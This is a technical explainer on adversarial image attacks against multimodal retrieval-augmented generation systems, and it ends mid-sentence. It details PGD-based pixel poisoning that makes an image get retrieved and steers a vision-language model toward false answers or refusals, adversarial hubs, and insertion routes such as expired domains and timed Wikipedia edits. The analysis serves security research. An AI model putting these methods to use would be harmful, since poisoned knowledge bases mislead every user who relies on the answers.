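# Adversarial attacks on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation and how well they transfer between models

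## How a multimodal retrieval-augmented system works and where an image can attack it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step picks a few entries from a collection, called the knowledge base, and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers a question. On its own, a language model has no information newer than its training data, sometimes makes up facts, and has gaps in fields such as medicine. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives these weaknesses as the reason for RAG and lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that use it.

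In multimodal RAG, the question, the stored entries or both include images, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, generates the answer. Some questions need a picture. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the beak of a male blue-chinned sapphire, a small bird, is thicker than its eye is wide. This is easy to see in a photograph, but few written descriptions would mention it.

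An attacker can also attack the system through its knowledge base. The system uses whatever the search returns as evidence, so an attacker who can add one image to the collection can influence answers without changing the model or the user's prompt. Images suit this attack because software can shift every pixel slightly, in a pattern that viewers barely notice but that greatly changes the model's output.

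### From the question to the answer

Suppose a company keeps its manuals as pictures of pages, and an employee types a question $q$. Before any question arrives, an embedding model $E$ has converted each stored image $I$ in the knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image for comparison. The model now embeds the question too, and a similarity function $S$ scores it against every stored image. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, write the two stages as

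$$\mathcal{R}(q,\mathcal{K})=\underset{I\in\mathcal{K}}{\text{top-}k}\; S\big(E(q),E(I)\big),\qquad g=\mathcal{G}\big(q,\mathcal{R}(q,\mathcal{K})\big).$$

The retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns the $k$ highest-scoring images, where $k$ is often 1 or 5, far smaller than the size of the collection. The generator $\mathcal{G}$, the vision-language model, writes the answer $g$ from the question and the retrieved images.

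The retriever returns the $k$ highest-scoring entries, so a malicious image only has to outscore the $k$-th best honest entry, even if it matches the question poorly. Raising $k$ lowers the score the image needs, but also gives the generator more honest entries.

Many retrievers represent each question and each image by a single vector and compare them by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

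The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$, it is 24/25, or 0.96. CLIP, a widely used model that places texts and images in one shared space, represents each text or image as a single vector.

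Document pages hold a lot of small detail, which one vector represents poorly. The paper *ColPali* (2024) therefore introduced a retriever of the same name that keeps many vectors per page and scores them by late interaction, also known as MaxSim:

$$\mathrm{LI}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\;\max_{1\le j\le N_d}\big\langle E_q^{(i)},E_d^{(j)}\big\rangle.$$

Here $N_q$ is the number of vectors for the question, roughly one per token (a word or piece of a word), and $N_d$ is the number of vectors for the page $d$. The angle brackets denote the dot product. The formula takes each question token's highest score against any page patch and adds these scores up. For example, a question might have two tokens and a page three patches. If the patches score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 against the first token and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 against the second, the page's total is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. According to *Spatially-Grounded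 Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025), ColPali divides a page of 448 × 448 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, giving 1,024 vectors of 128 numbers each.

To raise a cosine score, an attacker has to move one vector, while MaxSim requires each of the question's tokens to match some patch of the image, though not necessarily the same patch.

### Three designs and what an image must fool in each

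Some knowledge bases store image-text entries, such as an encyclopedia photograph with its caption. The retriever may compare the question with the picture, the text or a blend of the two, and the generator usually receives both picture and text. An attacker who controls the whole entry can simply write the false claim into the text. Liang and colleagues criticize most earlier attacks on multimodal RAG for relying mainly on words, rather than the picture, to induce the false answer.

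Visual document RAG stores images of document pages and searches them with text questions. It is appealing mostly because it avoids the long preparation that the older method requires. *ColPali* describes that method as extracting the words from a PDF by parsing or optical character recognition, detecting the layout, splitting the text into chunks and sometimes having a model describe the charts. Embedding the page image directly replaces all of these steps. The retriever and the generator then both work from the same pixels, with no intermediate text that anyone could inspect. Liang and colleagues also study searching ordinary photographs in this way, which they call shared-embedding retrieval.

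A third design puts text back in between. A captioning model writes a description $c_i$ of each image $I_i$, and the retriever compares the question with the description only:

$$S(q,I_i)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E_t(q),E_t(c_i)\big),$$

where $E_t$ is a text encoder. In the version that Liang and colleagues tested, the caption serves for the search alone and the generator sees the image without it. A pixel change that moves the image's own embedding achieves nothing at the search step here unless it also changes what the captioning model writes. The attacker has to deal with three models (captioner, text encoder, generator) where visual document RAG presents two. On the other hand, a caption that leaves out a small false detail lets the image through, and the detail is still there when the generator looks.

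### How an attacker computes the change to an image

An adversarial example is an input with a small change computed to make a model go wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such changes work using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker moves each of $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the sum therefore grows with $n$, even though no value moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 448 × 448 pixels has 602,112 values, so with $\epsilon$ = 8/255 the sum can shift by nearly 18,900 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the sum, because its positive and negative effects cancel out on average.

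Deep networks aren't linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis that they are close enough to linear for the argument to carry over. Their one-step attack did fool a range of networks. A single step is crude, however, and the usual tool today is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps and which researchers generally trace to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the form that lowers a loss, the update is

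$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

- $x$ is the original image and $x_t$ the altered image after $t$ steps.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the attacker wants. A retrieval loss falls as the image scores higher for the chosen questions, and a generation loss falls as the attacker's answer becomes more probable.
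- $\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction and rate at which the loss rises. The function $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps the direction and drops the rate.
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and $\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of all images within that budget of the original.
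- $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge.

Many descriptions have a plus sign where this one has a minus, because the attacks they describe raise the loss of the correct label instead of lowering the loss of a chosen one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the one-step attack. Implementations usually start from a random point within the budget. For example, the library *Torchattacks* (2020) adds uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ before the first step.

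The fraction 8/255 comes from how computers store pictures. An ordinary file stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and models usually divide these by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each colour value move by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range. Suppose a red value starts at 120 and the step size is 2/255. If the gradient is positive each time, the value falls to 118, 116, 114 and then 112. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection puts it back at 112. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255, so a nearly black pixel has less room to darken.

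The budget limits how much each pixel can change, which is only a rough measure of whether a person would notice. Eight levels of patterned noise are probably easier to see on the white margin of a scanned page than in a photograph of grass. Shereen and colleagues varied the budget on one pairing, CLIP with a small generator called SmolVLM, and chose 8/255 because the attack worked almost perfectly from that value upwards. They based this choice more on the attack's strength than on any test with human viewers.

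The update formula in their paper differs from the standard one. It has a plus sign, although the stated aim is to minimise the loss, and it clips each step instead of the accumulated change. Under this formula, with their step sizes falling from 0.003 to 0.0003 over 250 steps, a pixel could change by up to 0.41 of its range, about thirteen times the stated budget. The rest of their description fits standard PGD, so the formula is probably written imprecisely.

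PGD needs a loss that changes smoothly with the pixels. *ColPali* points out that MaxSim is fully differentiable, which makes the retriever trainable. The same property lets an attacker compute gradients with respect to the image. Top-$k$ selection isn't smooth, so attackers raise the image's score and hope that this improves its rank. To compute the gradients, they need either the model's weights or a surrogate, which is a model they can run and differentiate in place of the unknown one.

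If an attack fails to produce a working image in 250 steps, one may still exist. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that strong attacks may need thousands of steps to estimate a model's robustness accurately.

### What the attacker changes, knows and wants

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts threat models for RAG by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the capabilities depend mostly on which part of the input the attacker can change.

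An attacker can alter the picture in a user's question without changing the knowledge base. The altered picture can make the search retrieve the wrong entries or mislead the generator directly, but it affects only the questions that contain it. A malicious picture in the knowledge base can reach every user whose question retrieves it. An attacker may also change the text stored beside a picture, alone or together with the picture. Shereen and colleagues observe that defences against malicious user prompts do not protect against a poisoned entry, because they assume the knowledge base is trustworthy.

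An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the target model's weights and gradients, to black-box access, which doesn't. Papers use these terms differently. In the white-box setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker has the retriever's parameters but no access to the language model, while Shereen and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has both the retriever and the generator. Any comparison of "white-box" success rates from the two papers should therefore state this difference. White-box access is plausible because many systems run on openly published models, but the attacker must know which ones.

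The attacker's knowledge of the data also matters, and neither label describes it. Shereen and colleagues assume the attacker has a set of likely questions, the right answers, and page images from the same distribution as the target's knowledge base. An employee might have all of this, but an outsider would have to guess.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses specific questions and usually tries to produce a particular false answer, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive. A universal attack uses one image meant to be retrieved for every question and to spoil every answer, making the system useless. For their universal attack, Shereen and colleagues had the generator reply with a flat refusal. Tran and colleagues also include attacks that extract private documents or amplify bias against a group, which are separate problems from false or useless answers.

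### How a poisoned entry gets in

A poisoned entry is an image, or an image with text, that the attacker has placed in the knowledge base. An insider can add it directly, since many employees can upload files to their company's document store. An outsider can publish it on a web page that the operator's software later collects. Zou and colleagues mention edited Wikipedia articles, fake news and purpose-built websites, and they cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

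*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two such routes in detail. The first uses the fact that large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is published. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list controls what anyone who downloads the dataset later gets from that domain. The second route is through Wikipedia, whose official snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can work out to the minute when the snapshot will reach a given article and edit it just before. The snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor reverts it an hour later.

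The paper is about training data, so its results carry over to RAG only by analogy. The analogy is close if the operator builds the knowledge base once from such a snapshot. If the operator collects the pages again every day, a reverted edit disappears sooner, but new edits also arrive sooner.

Experiments on attacks generally skip the step of getting the malicious entry into the collection. Shereen and colleagues add their image directly to a benchmark collection of 1,000 or 1,538 pages, and Liang and colleagues do the same with collections of up to 30,000 images. Their reported success rates therefore apply only once the entry is in the collection.

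### Two conditions and their product

Zou and colleagues studied only text, but later work on images adopted their analysis. They wrote the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem and derived two conditions from it. The *retrieval condition* requires the malicious text to be among the top $k$ results for the target question. The *generation condition* requires the language model to give the attacker's answer when the malicious text is its only context. They reasoned that a text that succeeds alone is more likely to succeed alongside other texts. This is plausible, but it is a rule of thumb, because a text that produces the attacker's answer on its own may fail to do so when the context also includes four accurate texts.

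The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank very high but give the generator no information. Zou and colleagues avoided this conflict by joining two pieces of text, one for each condition. With five malicious texts per question in a knowledge base of about 2.7 million, the attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of the target questions on the Natural Questions dataset, without access to the retriever's parameters. An image is harder to split this way. In visual document RAG, the retriever and the generator both process the whole picture, so one set of pixel changes has to meet both conditions.

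Each condition has its own success rate. The *retrieval success rate* is the share of attacked questions for which the system retrieves the poisoned entry. The *generation success rate* is the share that the generator answers as the attacker wants when the entry is in its context. The *end-to-end success rate* counts only those questions for which both happen in the running system:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{target answer}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

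The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor concerns only the questions for which retrieval succeeded. Suppose an attacker goes after 100 questions in a system with $k=1$, and a tester also checks what the generator would do with the poisoned image in every case:

| | Target answer with the image in context | Other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image retrieved | 45 | 15 | 60 |
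| Image not retrieved | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Retrieval succeeds for 60 of 100 questions, and 45 of those 60 get the target answer. End-to-end success is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Many papers report the second factor with retrieval forced, meaning that they give the generator the poisoned image for every question, whether or not the retriever would have found it. In the table, this gives 80 out of 100. This is a legitimate way to study the generator by itself, but it doesn't measure how often the whole attack works. Multiplying 0.80 by the retrieval rate gives 0.48, which is close to the true 0.45 only because the generator here is about as easy to fool on questions where the retriever misses the poisoned image as on the others. For $k=1$, these two rates alone show only that end-to-end success is between 0.40 and 0.60. For larger $k$, a test with the poisoned image as the only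 context also leaves out the honest entries that would normally appear beside it.

Liang and colleagues report retrieval, generation and end-to-end success separately, which avoids the problem. Shereen and colleagues clearly mark their forced results, which show how much retrieval and generation success can differ. In their white-box universal attack on GME, a recent retriever, the generators gave the attacker's reply almost word for word when the image was the only context, with an average similarity to the target of 0.99 to 1.00. But the retriever never ranked that image first for any test question, so the attack would have changed no answers in a system with $k=1$.

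## Changing pixels so that an image is retrieved

To define the retrieval loss, Shereen and colleagues divide the questions they hold into a target set $Q^+$ and a set $Q^-$ of all the others. For a malicious image $I'$, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S\big(E(q),E(I')\big)-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S\big(E(q),E(I')\big).$$

The sum over $Q^+$ pulls the image's embedding towards the target questions. The sum over $Q^-$ pushes it away from other questions, so that users who ask them don't see the image. Suppose the image scores 0.30 for its one target question and 0.25 and 0.15 for two others. The loss is (0.25 + 0.15) − 0.30 = 0.10. If a pixel change moves these scores to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, the loss falls to −0.20. In a universal attack, $Q^-$ is empty, so the loss contains only the sum over $Q^+$.

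The loss doesn't depend on the legitimate pages in the knowledge base, so an attacker can compute it without seeing them. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the altered image will rank high, because its rank also depends on how well the legitimate pages score.

The formula also gives every question the same weight. With one target and 79 other questions, one term pulls the image toward the target while 79 push it away from the others. Questions about similar subjects have similar embeddings, so pushing the image away from the 79 can also lower its score for the target. The benefit is that, in their targeted attacks, the retriever never returned the image for an unrelated question.

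### How the gradient reaches the pixels

For a retriever with one vector per image, let $v=E(I')$ be the image's embedding and $u$ the embedding of a question. The gradient of their cosine with respect to $v$ is

$$\nabla_v\cos(u,v)=\frac{1}{\lVert v\rVert}\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-\cos(u,v)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

For a question embedding $u=(1,0)$ and an image embedding $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6 and its gradient with respect to $v$ is $(0.64,\,-0.48)$. The gradient is perpendicular to $v$, so a small step along it turns $v$ towards $u$ almost without changing its length.

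The attacker can't edit the embedding directly, only the pixels. An image encoder is a long chain of multiplications, additions and smooth functions, and the chain rule carries the gradient back through all of them:

$$\nabla_{I'}\mathcal{L}_R=J^{\top}\,\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_R.$$

The matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. Ordinary training software computes this product in one backward pass, and PGD uses the result for its next step. With MaxSim, the gradient for each question token runs only through the patch that currently best matches that token, which can change from one step to the next.

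An attacker can use the gradient to adjust pixels directly, but not text, because a language model first looks up each token in a table of vectors. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) points to this lookup as the place where the gradient stops. The gradient shows how the vector for "cheap" should change, but the improved vector usually doesn't match any word. The attacker has to swap in another token, check the score and try again, as in the HotFlip attack. The resulting passages often read like gibberish, whereas a pixel can change by one level out of 255 without anyone noticing.

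### Poisoned screenshots of documents

Zhuang and colleagues attacked two retrievers for document pages: DSE, which represents each page by one vector, and ColPali. They had the weights of both. Unlike Shereen and colleagues, they set no perturbation budget, so a colour value could end up anywhere between 0 and 255. They limited the visible damage in other ways and compared three methods:

- *Direct optimisation* changes the pixels of the page. It can restrict each step to the small percentage of values with the largest gradients.
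- *Noise optimisation* computes a separate noise image and adds it to the page, which makes the page look blurred.
- *Mask optimisation* shrinks the page and changes only a margin around it, so the original content stays intact.

The knowledge base held about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. Zhuang and colleagues started with the 100 pages that ranked lowest on average across all test questions. Altering each image took 3,000 steps, or about 10 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor for DSE and 20 minutes for ColPali.

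The first tests used questions known to the attacker, in ten groups of ten similar questions each. For each retriever, all 3,000 attempts ranked the page first for every question in its group, but these attempts allowed heavy visible damage. In a smaller test with one starting page, either changing 0.5% to 1% of the pixel values per step or using a margin of 3% was enough to put the page in the top five for every question.

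Unseen questions were much harder. Zhuang and colleagues optimised each page on about 30,000 training questions and tested it on 3,610 others from the same source. Direct optimisation gave these shares of test questions for which the page reached the top 1, 5, 10 or 100:

| Retriever | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 11.8% | 32.4% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| ColPali | 10.3% | 20.5% | 26.4% | 52.0% |

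The other two methods did almost as well on DSE, but on ColPali they reached the top ten for fewer than 10% of questions. The gradient with respect to added noise is the same as the gradient with respect to the page, so the weaker result for noise on ColPali probably comes from how the method clips the values.

They then moved one page, still optimised on the Wikipedia questions, into ViDoRe, a benchmark of ten other document collections. Against DSE, the page reached the top five for 69% of questions in one collection (DocVQA) and 53% in another (InfoVQA), but for 7% or fewer in each of the other eight. Against ColPali, the rates ranged from zero, for a collection in French, to 37%.

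Oddly, the attack did better on DocVQA than on the kind of question it was optimised for. One likely reason is that the ViDoRe collections Shereen and colleagues used have only 1,000 and 1,538 pages, so reaching the top five requires outranking far fewer pages than in a collection of 1.2 million. The experiment changed both the collection's size and its subject, so it can't separate their effects.

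Adding more images helped the attacker. Zhuang and colleagues sorted the training questions into 100 clusters and made one image for each. On a ViDoRe collection about artificial intelligence, this raised top-five success from 4% to 54% against DSE and from 12% to 30% against ColPali.

### Adversarial hubs

Some items in a search collection come up for far too many questions without any attack. Researchers call such an item a hub. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made hubs on purpose. They average the embeddings of $n$ sample questions, each scaled to length 1, and move the image towards this average $c$, the centroid:

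$$c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E(q_i)}{\lVert E(q_i)\rVert},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\cos\big(E(I'),\,c\big).$$

For a single-vector retriever, this is equivalent to the universal retrieval loss, because the image's average cosine similarity with the questions equals its cosine similarity with $c$ times the length of $c$, which is constant. The attacker saves computation by embedding the questions once and then optimizing the image toward a single vector.

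Their main test used ImageBind, a model that embeds six kinds of input in one space, and 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions as queries. They computed each hub from 100 captions, with a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 PGD steps. Across 100 hubs, each was the top result for an average of 85.1% of the captions, or more than 21,000. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. The rate was 62.8% with a budget of 8/255 and 91.5% with 64/255, so raising the budget beyond 16/255 makes the change more visible but adds little to the rate.

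Targets other than the exact average can also work. Zhang and colleagues tried the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample embeddings, and the rate was 85.3%. When they aimed at the single most central caption in the sample, the rate fell to 11.8%.

A hub takes the top place but does not change the order of the other images. The share of captions whose correct photograph came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, while the share with the correct photograph in the top five fell only from 72.7% to 69.6%. The generator in a RAG system therefore often misses the correct photograph at $k=1$ but usually still receives it at $k=5$, along with the malicious image.

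The sample of questions used to make a hub has to resemble the real ones. Hubs made from video captions came first for 35.8% of the photograph captions, and hubs made from descriptions of birds came first for 4.8%. This resemblance matters less when the attacker targets a single subject. Zhang and colleagues grouped captions by meaning and made hubs for single groups. These hubs came first for every caption in their own group and for 8.6% of the rest. The perfect score is partly due to the design, since each hub seems to have been tested on the captions used to make it. But hubs made from video captions came first for 91.1% of the photograph captions in the same group. The loss has no term that pushes the hub away from other questions, which may be why these hubs were retrieved for unrelated captions while the targeted images of Shereen and colleagues never were.

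### How many questions one image can serve

An image can be close to one question because its embedding only has to point in the same direction as that question's embedding. Getting one image close to several questions is harder, because their embeddings point in different directions and the image has only one embedding to match them all.

Take $n$ questions with embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of length 1, and an image with embedding $v$ of length 1. The image's average cosine with the questions is the dot product of $v$ with the centroid $c$. A dot product with a vector of length 1 can't exceed the other vector's length, so

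$$\min_i\; u_i\cdot v\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\cdot v\;=\;c\cdot v\;\le\;\lVert c\rVert.$$

If the questions are mutually orthogonal, meaning that every pair has a cosine of zero, then only the $n$ products of a vector with itself remain in the squared length of $c$:

$$\lVert c\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}u_i\cdot u_j=\frac{n}{n^2}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \min_i\,u_i\cdot v\le\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

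For four questions the smallest cosine is at most 0.5, and for a hundred it is at most 0.1. An image whose embedding points exactly along $c$ reaches this bound, and no choice of pixels can exceed it.

Whether 0.5 is enough depends on how high the honest pages score. If the best honest page for each question scores $s$, one image can outscore those pages on fewer than $1/s^2$ orthogonal questions. The most it can win is eleven questions when the best honest pages score 0.3, but only one when they score 0.8, because with two questions the image would score 0.71 or less on at least one of them.

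Real questions are not orthogonal. They share grammar and often a subject, and their embeddings lean in a common direction. If the average cosine between two different questions is $\rho$, the same calculation gives

$$\lVert c\rVert=\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt\rho$ as $n$ grows, where the orthogonal case approaches zero. Once $\sqrt\rho$ exceeds the honest score $s$, the bound no longer limits the number of questions at all.

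### Why a modality gap helps the attacker

In some shared embedding spaces, texts and images occupy separate regions, which is called the modality gap. The gap lowers the similarity scores of unmodified images, because even a photograph that matches a caption lies some distance from it. An attacker can change an image's pixels so that its embedding leaves the image region and moves towards the captions.

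Zhang and colleagues measured the relevant cosines in ImageBind:

| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A text and the other texts | 0.219 |
| An image and the other images | 0.292 |
| A random image and the texts | 0.014 |
| A caption and its correct image | 0.311 |
| A caption and the adversarial hub | 0.392 |
| A caption and the centre of all captions | 0.454 |

With $\rho$ = 0.219, the formula allows an average cosine of up to about 0.47 for any number of captions, close to the measured 0.454. Honest images average only 0.311 with their own captions, so a single image can score well above that average. The hub averaged 0.392 within its pixel budget. Some captions have an honest image that scores well above 0.311, which is consistent with the hub failing to rank first for about 15% of captions.

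For comparison, when the queries are images, the unaltered entries lie in the same region as the queries and should score higher. In a test with pictures of birds, ImageBind's hubs came first for only 5.5% of query photographs, although they reached the top ten for 87.7%. That collection held just 200 images, so the top ten covered a twentieth of it. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the modality gap explains the difference between the two tests, and their measurements fit this well. However, the tests also differed in their pictures and the size of the collection.

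### CLIP, ColPali and GME under the universal attack

If the explanation is right, a universal image should succeed where legitimate pages score low and fail where they score high. Shereen and colleagues attacked CLIP, ColPali and GME, which, like CLIP, uses one vector per page. The table shows how often the malicious image ranked first as the number of target questions grew. The ranges cover the three generators they attacked jointly with each retriever, and each value averages five starting images.

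| Retriever | One question | Two unrelated questions | Five similar questions | All questions (unseen test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 50–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 60–80% | 40–50% | 20–24% | 0% |

The image from the universal attack ranked in the top five for 99–100% of test questions with CLIP, 5–6% with ColPali and 13–19% with GME. On a second collection, of company reports, it ranked first for 71–73% of questions with CLIP, 4–5% with ColPali and none with GME.

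CLIP and GME fit the prediction. For CLIP, attacking all questions worked slightly better than attacking five, which the loss can explain. Unlike the universal attack, the five-question attack uses a loss that pushes the image away from every other question, and so away from the common direction that makes a hub possible.

The evidence that the modality gap causes the difference is weaker. Shereen and colleagues used UMAP to project the embeddings onto two dimensions. Questions and pages formed separate clusters for CLIP but mixed for ColPali and GME. This projection distorts distances, and they report no average cosines like those for ImageBind. The average cosine between questions and the average cosine between a question and its correct page would settle the matter for GME. If the square root of the first is smaller than the second, the bound explains the resistance.

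CLIP is also bad at this task. It ranked a relevant page first for 21% of questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so a malicious image faced weak competition from genuine pages. Poor retrieval doesn't always make an attack easy, though. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, AudioCLIP had the worst retrieval without an attack, at 18.8%, but also the lowest success rate for hubs, at 62.0%.

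The $1/\sqrt n$ bound doesn't apply to ColPali, because each page has 1,024 vectors and different questions can match different patches. If an attacker could set each patch's vector freely, one page could hold a perfect match for every token of about fifty twenty-token questions. A small pixel budget rules this out in practice, because the encoder mixes information between patches and every patch can change only slightly. ColPali's resistance must therefore come from something other than the bound, such as legitimate pages that match most of a question's tokens well.

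These results also don't show that ColPali is safe from a single image. Shereen and colleagues used the same limited pixel changes to control both retrieval and the generator's answer, which left less room to improve retrieval. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on pixel changes and targeted only retrieval. Their attack ranked a page first for every question in groups of ten, and for 10.3% of unseen questions in a far larger collection. On what appears to be the same collection that Shereen and colleagues used, their page reached ColPali's top five for 12% of questions. That is about twice the rate of the joint attack but still low for an image with unlimited pixel changes, though the page was optimised on questions from elsewhere.

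### Replacing MaxSim

To find out whether MaxSim protects ColPali, Shereen and colleagues repeated the universal attack with other ways of scoring. They also ran the model with and without the text prompt that normally accompanies the page image. The share of questions for which the malicious image came first was:

| Score | With text prompt | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSim (best patch for each token) | 0% | 0% |
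| Average over all patches | 25% | 25% |
| Softmax in place of the maximum | 15% | 5% |
| Cosine of the averaged vectors | 5% | 5% |

They conclude that MaxSim partly explains the robustness. The test set contained about 20 questions, so 5% is one question and 25% is five. Zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. The difference between zero and five questions is suggestive, but the differences between zero, one and three could easily be chance.

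The 25% also has an explanation that has little to do with the maximum. Averaging a token's dot products over all patches gives the same result as taking its dot product with the average patch vector $\bar d$. Summed over the question's tokens, the score becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\big\langle E_q^{(i)},E_d^{(j)}\big\rangle=\Big\langle\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}E_q^{(i)},\;\bar d\,\Big\rangle.$$

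This score is higher for a page whose average vector is long. The patch vectors of a normal page point in many directions and partly cancel out when averaged, but an attacker can align them. Taking the cosine of the same two averaged vectors removes the effect of their lengths, and the malicious image then ranked first for only one question in 20. This variant is the closest to an ordinary single-vector retriever, and it was nearly as resistant to the attack as ColPali.

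ColPali learned its vectors for use with MaxSim, so swapping in another score after training probably also worsens its ranking of benign pages, which makes them easier for the attacker's page to outrank. Shereen and colleagues report only the attack's success for these variants, not how well they retrieve benign pages, so this can't be checked from their results. The ablation shows that changing the score can make ColPali easier to attack, but not that MaxSim is what makes a retriever robust. GME, which uses cosine similarity with one vector per page, resisted the universal attack without MaxSim.

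## Optimising one image for retrieval and generation together

The pages that Zhuang and colleagues pushed up the ranking would mostly have given a generator a distorted Wikipedia article on the wrong subject. To control the answer too, the attacker adds a second loss, computed through the generator, and minimises it together with the retrieval loss.

Shereen and colleagues described such an attack on visual document RAG in an April 2025 preprint. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026, and the numbers below come from that version unless the text names the preprint.

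### The generation loss

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The attacker fixes a target answer $a^*$ of $T$ tokens in advance. Cross-entropy measures how improbable that answer is under the model:

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(a^*_t\mid q,\ \text{images},\ a^*_1,\dots,a^*_{t-1}\big).$$

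The attacker feeds the model the question, the images and the whole target answer, and a single forward pass gives the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. The model doesn't have to generate any text, which would mean picking a token at each position, and that discrete choice would block the gradient.

Suppose the three tokens of a short target answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is 0.08, and the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. If a pixel change raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product becomes 0.684 and the loss falls to 0.38. Any loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees the exact target answer from a model that always picks its most probable token. The product is then above one half, so each target token has a probability above one half and is the most probable at its position.

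Shereen and colleagues add this loss up over all the questions the attacker holds:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{G}(q_i,\ \mathcal{I}_{k-1}\cup I'),\ a_i^*\big).$$

For a question in the target set $Q^+$, $a_i^*$ is the attacker's false answer. For every other question, it is the correct answer, so that the generator still answers correctly even if the search returns the image. In a targeted attack, the same pixels must therefore change some answers and leave the rest unchanged. The universal attack has a simpler aim, since its target is the same refusal for every question.

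The set $\mathcal{I}_{k-1}$ stands for the other pages the generator would receive. The attacker doesn't know which pages these will be, so they draw $k-1$ pages at random from a sample of the knowledge base. For $k=1$, the set is empty and the generator receives only the malicious image.

### Adding the two losses

The combined loss is a weighted sum, and its gradient is the same weighted sum of the two gradients:

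$$\mathcal{L}_{RAG}=\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G,\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{RAG}=\lambda_R\nabla\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\nabla\mathcal{L}_G.$$

The two gradients are easy to add for images because both models start from the same picture. Once the attacker has backpropagated each gradient through that model's own resizing, both gradients have one number per colour value in the picture, so the attacker can add them entry by entry.

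Take an image with only two pixel values. The retrieval gradient is (1, −1) and the generation gradient is (−1.5, −2). With weights 2 and 1, the sum is (2 − 1.5, −2 − 2) = (0.5, −4). With equal weights, it is (−0.5, −3). PGD moves each value against the sign of the gradient, so the first pixel gets darker with weights 2 and 1 but brighter with equal weights. The second gets brighter either way. Multiplying each loss's own gradient by these moves shows what the choice costs, per unit of step size and to a first approximation:

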